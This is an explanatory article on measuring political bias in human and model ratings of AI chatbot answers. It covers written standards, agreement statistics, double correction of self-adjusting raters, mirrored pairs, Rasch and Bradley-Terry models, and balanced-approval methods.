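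Evaluators follow a flowchart to judge neutrality. They first classify the user's prompt, for example as a factual question, a request for a particular task, a prompt with a loaded premise or a question about values. They then apply the rules for that type. A one-sided answer can pass if the user asked for a speech in favour of rent control, but an answer to "Should cities cap rents?" needs balance. The flowchart ends with a verdict on whether the answer is approximately neutral. If it isn't, evaluators use a second flowchart to classify the answer as leaning left, leaning right or having no clear lean.

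The flowchart takes some decisions away from the rater. With only a general instruction, the rent-control rater might mark down the speech because it agreed with her. Under the flowchart, the speech's one-sidedness is not a fault.

#### Krippendorff's alpha

Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that raters would sometimes agree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

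An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict. On new test answers, the experts' alpha was 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65 for political lean, so they disagreed 28% as often as chance would predict on neutrality and 35% as often on lean. If half of all neutrality verdicts were "neutral", two experts choosing at random would disagree on 50% of answers, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean that the actual experts disagreed on about 14%.

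These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only about 160 test answers for neutrality (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.83) and 100 for lean (0.51 to 0.78).

The results also don't show that the flowchart itself produced the agreement, because no comparison group answered a general question about bias. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, classifying the sources that answers cite, where alpha rose from 0.74 with the first guidelines to 0.82 with the revised ones. A rule does not guarantee agreement. Alpha was only 0.39 when experts judged whether factual claims were true, mostly because they disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For instance, they could reasonably differ on how much evidence supports a claim about what "most states" say.

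#### Models as graders

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five kinds. A model may dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's political stance, present political opinions as its own, cover a disputed issue one-sidedly, or refuse a political question without good reason. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions that cover 100 topics, each from five political angles. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

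Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to two requests from opposing political perspectives. Its main criterion, even-handedness, is whether both answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported. Two more criteria cover whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded answers to 1,350 such prompt pairs.

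| Standard | What the grader compares or checks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde and colleagues | One answer against the rules for its type of prompt | Experts, then models tested against the experts' verdicts |
| OpenAI | One answer against five kinds of bias | GPT-5 thinking |
| Anthropic | Two answers to opposing requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models as a check |

The standards can treat the same answer differently. OpenAI does not count one-sided coverage as bias if the user asked for it, whereas Anthropic records whether even a persuasive essay acknowledges the other side. A rater told only to be objective would have to decide for herself how to rate a one-sided answer that the user requested.

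Using a model as the grader removes the motive to impress colleagues, but a model can have other biases, including a preference for its own outputs. Anthropic's results do not suggest strong favouritism, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) slightly higher scores for even-handedness than it gave the two Claude models (95% and 94%). When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar evaluation agreed 85% of the time.

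These percentages cannot be compared directly with alpha, because they include agreement by chance. If 90% of pairs were even-handed, two graders who guessed "even-handed" at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Agreement of 92% would then give an alpha of about 0.56, and 85% would give about 0.17. The true alphas depend on how often graders gave each verdict.

### When the standard itself is biased

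A written standard may contain its writers' bias. Axt and To describe a bank officer who commits to judging loan applicants on their payment history. This seemingly objective rule may disadvantage Black applicants because of past discrimination in housing and lending. The source rules in *NewsBench* flag Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, which they class as state-funded but editorially independent. Experts who apply this distinction will agree with each other whether or not it is right.

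A biased standard can do more damage than a vague instruction. Raters who guess at their own biases make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out. If they all apply a rule that lowers one side's scores by 0.3 points, that side's average will be 0.3 points too low, however many raters there are. Training makes this worse if the trainer's "correct" scores have the same bias.

People can read a written rule, dispute it and change it for every rater at once, while a developer may never learn what a rater privately believes about her own bias. A developer can also test a rule on mirrored pairs, which are answers that take opposite sides and are meant to be equally good. If answers on one side keep failing, the developer can check which rule they break and whether the two answers in each pair really are equally good.

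This reply is stronger when the standard is public. Anthropic has published its test questions and grading instructions, while Wilde and colleagues have published only the main principles of their flowcharts and kept the full versions private. They acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree with their rules, and recruited experts with a range of perspectives to avoid favouring one faction. Under their flowcharts, most of the lopsided failures by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT counted as left-leaning, and most of Grok's as right-leaning. The rules can therefore detect a lean in either direction, though they may be stricter about one than the other.

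A strict standard can also mislead developers about what to aim for. The sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias, so a developer who insisted on zero might push a model away from answers that its own experts consider good. Anthropic likewise warns that models would rarely count as even-handed if the criteria were too detailed, for example if they required words such as "although" to appear in the same place in both answers.

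### A rewritten instruction

The example below is an illustration for a 7-point scale, and nobody has tested it. The poor instruction is:

> Be fair and objective. Do not let your political views affect your scores.

A better one would be:

> 1. Decide whether the user wants facts, the case for one side, or help with a disputed question.
> 2. Start with 7 points. Take off one for each factual claim that reliable evidence contradicts, up to three.
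> 3. Take off two points if the answer gives reasons for only one side of a disputed question and the user did not ask for one side.
> 4. Take off one point if the AI presents a political opinion as its own.
> 5. For each fault you marked or decided not to mark, ask whether you would have done the same if the answer had supported the other side. If not, check the text again.
> 6. Enter the resulting score. Do not adjust it to make up for your own views. If it seems wrong, explain why in the comments.

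The fifth rule draws on research on considering the opposite, but it tells the rater to reread the text instead of adjusting the score. The sixth lets her object to the standard without secretly replacing it with her own. If two answers to "Should cities cap rents?" each give reasons for only one side and have no other faults, both should score 5, whichever side she supports.

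## Measuring and adjusting for what bias remains

Even raters who have a written standard may still privately adjust their scores to offset their own political leanings. Developers mostly work with averages over many raters, so they need to know how these adjustments have already changed an average before they try to remove bias from it.

### What self-correction does to an average

Suppose a panel scores mirrored pairs of equal quality, and 70% of the raters lean left and 30% lean right. The gap is the score of the left-leaning answer minus the score of the right-leaning one. When nobody corrects, left-leaning raters produce a gap of +0.8 points and right-leaning raters a gap of −0.8. The panel's average is:

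0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.8) = +0.32

If every rater then corrects by 1.1 points, the gap becomes −0.3 for left-leaning raters and +0.3 for right-leaning raters, and the panel's average gap becomes −0.12. The panel now treats the two sides more equally than before, even though every rater has overcorrected.

An analyst knows that 70% of the panel leans left but doesn't know that the raters have corrected themselves. She subtracts the +0.32 she expects their politics to have added and gets −0.44. This is double correction, a statistical adjustment for raw bias applied to ratings that the raters had already corrected. The result is further from zero than if nobody had corrected anything.

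Let L be the share of raters who lean left, and suppose both camps have the same raw bias b and make the same correction c. Then:

average gap before the analyst's adjustment = (2L − 1) × (b − c)

average gap after it = −(2L − 1) × c

Her adjustment subtracts all of b, so the correction the raters had already made remains as error. This reduces the total error only if they had removed less than half of their bias themselves, and increases it if they had removed more than half.

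Analysts have met a similar problem with other biases. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) tested a method that gives less weight to crowd workers who label the most items. In simulations, the method helped when the busiest workers were the least accurate and did harm when they were the most accurate. On a real dataset where busy workers tended to be less accurate, it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.9% with two labels per item. On another dataset without that tendency, accuracy went from 88.2% to 88.0%. Ueda and colleagues point out that an analyst usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because finding out would require the correct labels.

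#### From gaps to choices

Many raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Analysts often describe such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* groups with the Elo system as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The model gives each answer a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

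share preferring the left answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference in strength))

The difference is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the left answer. One point on a 7-point scale doesn't necessarily equal one unit of log-odds, but treating the gaps above as log-odds shows roughly what they would mean for a panel that chooses between answers.

| Panel | Average gap | Left answer preferred |
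|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects | +0.32 | 58% |
| Everyone corrects by 1.1 | −0.12 | 47% |
| Everyone corrects, then the analyst subtracts 0.32 | −0.44 | 39% |

The answers are equally good, so the correct figure is 50%. A reward model trained on the last row would score right-leaning answers higher, even though most of the raters lean left.

#### Balanced panels

A developer could instead recruit equal numbers from both camps, or give the smaller camp's scores more weight. The camps' biases then cancel out if neither camp corrects for its bias or if both overcorrect by the same amount, but not if only one camp corrects.

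| Who corrects by 1.1 | Left-leaning raters' gap | Right-leaning raters' gap | 70/30 panel | 50/50 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.32 | 0 |
| Everyone | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Left-leaning raters only | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.55 |

In the last row, both camps score the right-leaning answer higher, one out of preference and the other out of caution. The balanced panel treats the two answers less equally than the lopsided one does, and much less equally than a lopsided panel in which no rater corrects for bias.

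No study has measured whether AI raters in one political camp correct more for their own bias than raters in the other, but such a difference could easily arise. Left-leaning raters who have read that chatbots lean left have a particular reason to suspect themselves. In the persuasion experiments by Petty and colleagues, people with strong feelings about a rival university seem to have ignored the instruction to correct, so the camp that feels more strongly might correct less. Balancing a panel evens out the number of raters from each camp, but a developer still has to check whether the two camps correct to the same degree.

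### Measuring the residual

To adjust the scores safely, an analyst needs to know only the residual bias, not how much of it comes from raw bias and how much from correction. She can measure the residual bias by mixing well-matched mirrored pairs into the raters' ordinary work.

One rater's gap is hard to measure precisely. If it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 pairs would give her average to within about 0.44 points either way, which is too rough to distinguish an overcorrection of 0.3 points from equal treatment. She would have to score about 87 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. The average for a whole camp is more practical to measure. If bias also varies among the camp's raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 of them scoring 20 pairs each would give the camp's average to within about 0.11 points, apart from any error in matching the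 pairs.

#### The interaction test

A regression can estimate both camps' residuals at once. Code a rater's position as ½ if she leans left and −½ if she leans right, and code the answer's side in the same way. Then fit:

score = constant + p × position + s × side + i × (position × side) + noise

Here p is how much more generous left-leaning raters are to all answers, and s is the rating gap between the left and right answers, averaged over the two camps. The interaction, i, is the left-leaning raters' gap minus the right-leaning raters' gap. Half of i is the average bias towards one's own side, so a negative i means that raters are, on average, harder on their own side.

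| Who corrects by 1.1 | Average gap (s) | Interaction (i) | Average bias towards own side (i ÷ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Everyone | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Left-leaning raters only | −0.55 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

By itself, the interaction in the last row suggests that raters mildly favour their own sides, when in fact one camp overcorrects and the other doesn't correct at all. The analyst needs s as well to see this. The left-leaning raters' gap is s + i ÷ 2, or −0.3, and the right-leaning raters' gap is s − i ÷ 2, or −0.8. This works only with mirrored pairs, because with ordinary answers an s of −0.55 might just mean that the left-leaning answers were worse.

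Comparing rater groups only by their average leniency can hide most of how they differ. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses people's ratings of social media comments about people of colour. White annotators gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average. The regression also found an interaction between the annotator's race and the comment's content. For example, annotators of colour reacted more strongly to some comments whose meaning depended on context. The interaction was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation that the other terms left unexplained, but the difference in averages would not have revealed it.

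### Why a rater's severity does not reveal her bias

An ordinary regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, though raters may find one of them much harder to take. Researchers who study exams often use a many-facet Rasch model instead. It estimates how several things affect the odds that a rater gives a score of k and not the score just below it:

log [P(score k) ÷ P(score k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

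Quality is how good the answer is, and difficulty is how hard it is to earn high marks on a given criterion. High marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for clarity, for example. Severity is the rater's tendency to give low scores regardless of what she is judging, and the threshold is how hard it is to reach each point on the scale.

Severity cannot show political bias, because a severe rater marks down both sides. Suppose three raters score the left and right answers in mirrored pairs. The first gives both sides an average of 5, the second gives the left 5.4 and the right 4.6, and the third gives the left 4.85 and the right 5.15. All three average 5 overall, so the model would treat them as about equally severe, although the second favours the left and the third favours the right. Adjusting for severity would move a rater's two scores together and leave the gap between them unchanged.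 The adjustment is still useful when different raters score the two halves of a pair, since one half may happen to get the stricter raters.

Researchers have long measured severity inconsistently. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on job ratings and found three different measures of it. The most common compared a rater's average with the middle of the scale, which makes sense only if the people being rated really are average. Another compared raters' averages across everyone they had rated. Neither measure would detect a rater who is generous to one group and equally harsh to another.

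In practice, raters can differ in severity without favoring one group of examinees over another. In a study of the writing and speaking sections of a German language test, Eckes found that raters differed strongly in severity but, as a group, showed no bias related to the examinees' gender.

#### Adding the missing term

To detect a bias towards one side, the analyst has to add a term for the combination of rater and side. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, did this in three ways with 50,000 social media comments that about 10,000 people had rated on ten aspects of hate speech. The simplest was to estimate each rater's severity separately on comments targeting Black people and comments targeting White people, then take the difference. The other two added an interaction term to the model, either for each rater or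 for each group of raters.

With the first method, the median Black annotator's odds of choosing the next higher rating were 1.42 times as high for a comment targeting Black people as for a comparable one targeting White people. For the median White annotator, the odds ratio was 0.97. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.00013), but most individual annotators' interaction terms were not, which is another reason to measure groups before individuals. Agreement statistics did not reveal the pattern, because Black annotators agreed among themselves about as well as White annotators did.

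Sachdeva and colleagues call this a difference in sensitivity rather than "bias" because such comments have no agreed correct rating. The same caution applies to political answers. An interaction shows that two camps differ, but determining which is wrong requires a reference, such as a mirrored pair.

The reference also has to enter the model before the main measures, such as quality and severity, are estimated. Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* explains that Facets, a program many researchers use for these models, estimates those measures first, then holds them fixed while it looks for interactions. Suppose it analyses the 70/30 panel when no rater has corrected for bias. If we again treat points as log-odds, the first stage would count the majority's bias as about 0.32 points of extra quality in the left-leaning answer. Left-leaning raters would then seem to favour their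 own side by only 0.48 points and right-leaning raters by 1.12, when both favour it by 0.8. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the two halves of each mirrored pair at equal quality before she estimates anything else.

#### Rater models in AI evaluation

Researchers have recently begun to use these statistical models on AI evaluations, mainly to allow for strict and lenient raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 15 trained people had given to summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest average score of the models, between the human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. After adjustment for the raters' severity and their use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both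 T5 and the human-written summaries. One rater who scored harshly and stayed near the middle of the scale had contributed to the low raw average of the model that ranked first after adjustment.

The new ranking is uncertain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model that included the source, so they fit the model to each source separately, which makes the adjusted scores harder to compare. They describe the work as a proof of concept, but it does show that the developer must have different raters score enough of the same answers. If one group of raters scores only answers that nobody else scores, the analyst cannot tell harsh raters from bad answers.

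Others have applied the models to AI systems that act as raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to people's and language models' ratings of summaries, with a term for severity but none for a rater's preference between sides. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, included both kinds of term for nine language models that rated hate speech. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment at the value estimated from human ratings. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Their severity also changed with the group a comment targeted, which a single severity score for each model would have hidden. Of the 126 interaction terms, 82 were significant, and all nine models labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily.

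A rater's correction may also change during a job. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common rater models assume a rater's severity is the same for everyone she rates and does not depend on the order in which she rates them. A rater who corrects carefully at first but later forgets to would break the second assumption, so mirrored pairs should appear throughout a job, not only at the start.

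None of these applications measures how raters' politics affect their ratings of AI answers. Researchers could measure this with the existing method once someone collects raters' political positions along with their scores.

### Asking people what they approve of

Raters correct themselves because someone has asked them to be neutral. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead ask people what they personally think of an answer, then work out its neutrality from the approval of people on opposing sides.

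The study used 20 American controversies that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. It adapted ten questions on each from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily slanted, and collected eight answers to every question. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama models. GPT also wrote three more, one for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs.

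Each of the 7,434 participants considered four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer and the model. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings, which Stray and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

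Asking participants for their positions first could make them self-conscious, as Hube and colleagues feared. It probably did less harm here because the participants had no neutral standard to meet, though some may still have approved of an answer partly to seem fair-minded.

#### Maximum equal approval

Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that an answer y receives from the two sides. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, P, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier that the two sides approve of most equally:

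y* = the answer y in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier matters because two sides can dislike an answer equally. An answer that scores 0.3 with both is perfectly balanced, but it is not on the frontier if another scores 0.6 with both. Because the formula averages each side separately, a side with 70% of the participants gets no extra weight.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues with maximum equal approval |
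|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer did best overall, and each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer written for that side. The gap was larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives and police funding for liberals. The two sides rated Grok's ordinary answers almost as evenly as the balanced ones, but those answers reached the frontier on only 5% of issues because both sides usually preferred another answer. The other four models' ordinary answers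 were more popular with liberals on average, though this varied by issue.

The two one-sided answers are a rough mirrored pair. Conservatives preferred their own side's answer by 0.27 (0.74 against 0.47), and liberals preferred theirs by the same amount (0.75 against 0.48). This suggests that neither side was simply more hostile to AI, so the difference in approval of GPT's ordinary answers probably comes from their content. The gaps are not estimates of b, because participants rated their approval of the answers, not the answers' quality.

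On average, participants rated the balanced answer no more than 2% lower for fairness than an answer written for their own side, but their approval dropped further. People seem able to call an answer fair while liking it less, so a developer who treats questions about fairness and approval as interchangeable may misread her results.

#### Approval and accuracy

An answer that both sides approve of may be wrong. Suppose good evidence shows that a particular rent cap reduced housebuilding. An answer that reports this might score 0.50 with supporters of rent control and 0.75 with opponents, while a vaguer answer that omits the finding might score 0.66 and 0.67. Both could be on the frontier, and the vaguer one would win.

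Stray and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, and that many apparent disputes about facts are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect the criterion to make answers more accurate, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak or incomplete arguments for their own. They acknowledge that this still needs testing.

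The reply is plausible when at least one side would notice the mistake and care about it. In the rent-control example, opponents cared, and their approval fell from 0.75 to 0.67, but the vaguer answer still won under the criterion because the two sides' scores were closer. Approval also wouldn't expose a false claim that both sides believe. A developer could deal with both problems by checking facts first and comparing approval only among the answers that pass, but that again requires a written standard and people to apply it.

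### A combined protocol

PARETO's method is suited to finding out whether people on both sides will accept an answer, and a written standard to finding out whether the answer is accurate and well argued. A developer can use both, but should not mix them in a single set of scores. If half of the left-leaning raters give their personal view, with a gap of +0.8, and the other half overcorrect to −0.3, their average of +0.25 measures neither what left-leaning people like nor how good the answers are.

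The steps below put these methods together. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on raters of AI outputs.

1. Record each rater's position on each issue, in a separate survey or after she has finished rating. Don't rely on party or ideology. In PARETO, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main divide between liberals and conservatives.
2. Ask every rater for a personal view, or ask every rater for a judgement under the written standard. Tell them which it is.
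3. For personal views, tell raters not to make allowances for their politics. Report each side's average separately, and have other people check the facts.
4. For judgements under a standard, spread unmarked mirrored pairs through the work, on several issues. Have several raters from both camps score each pair.
5. Estimate each camp's residual from those pairs, with its margin of error. If the estimate is too rough to show a direction, collect more pairs and leave the scores alone for now.
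6. Subtract only the residual measured under the instructions that the raters actually received. Check the adjustment on mirrored pairs that played no part in the estimate, and measure again whenever the instructions or the panel change.

Suppose the 70/30 panel, in which everyone corrects by 1.1, scores two new answers about rent control, and the answer in favour leads by 0.10 points. The mirrored pairs show that the panel's residual bias is −0.12, so the adjusted lead is 0.22 points. An analyst who assumed that a left-leaning panel must favour the left by 0.32 would put that answer 0.22 points behind.
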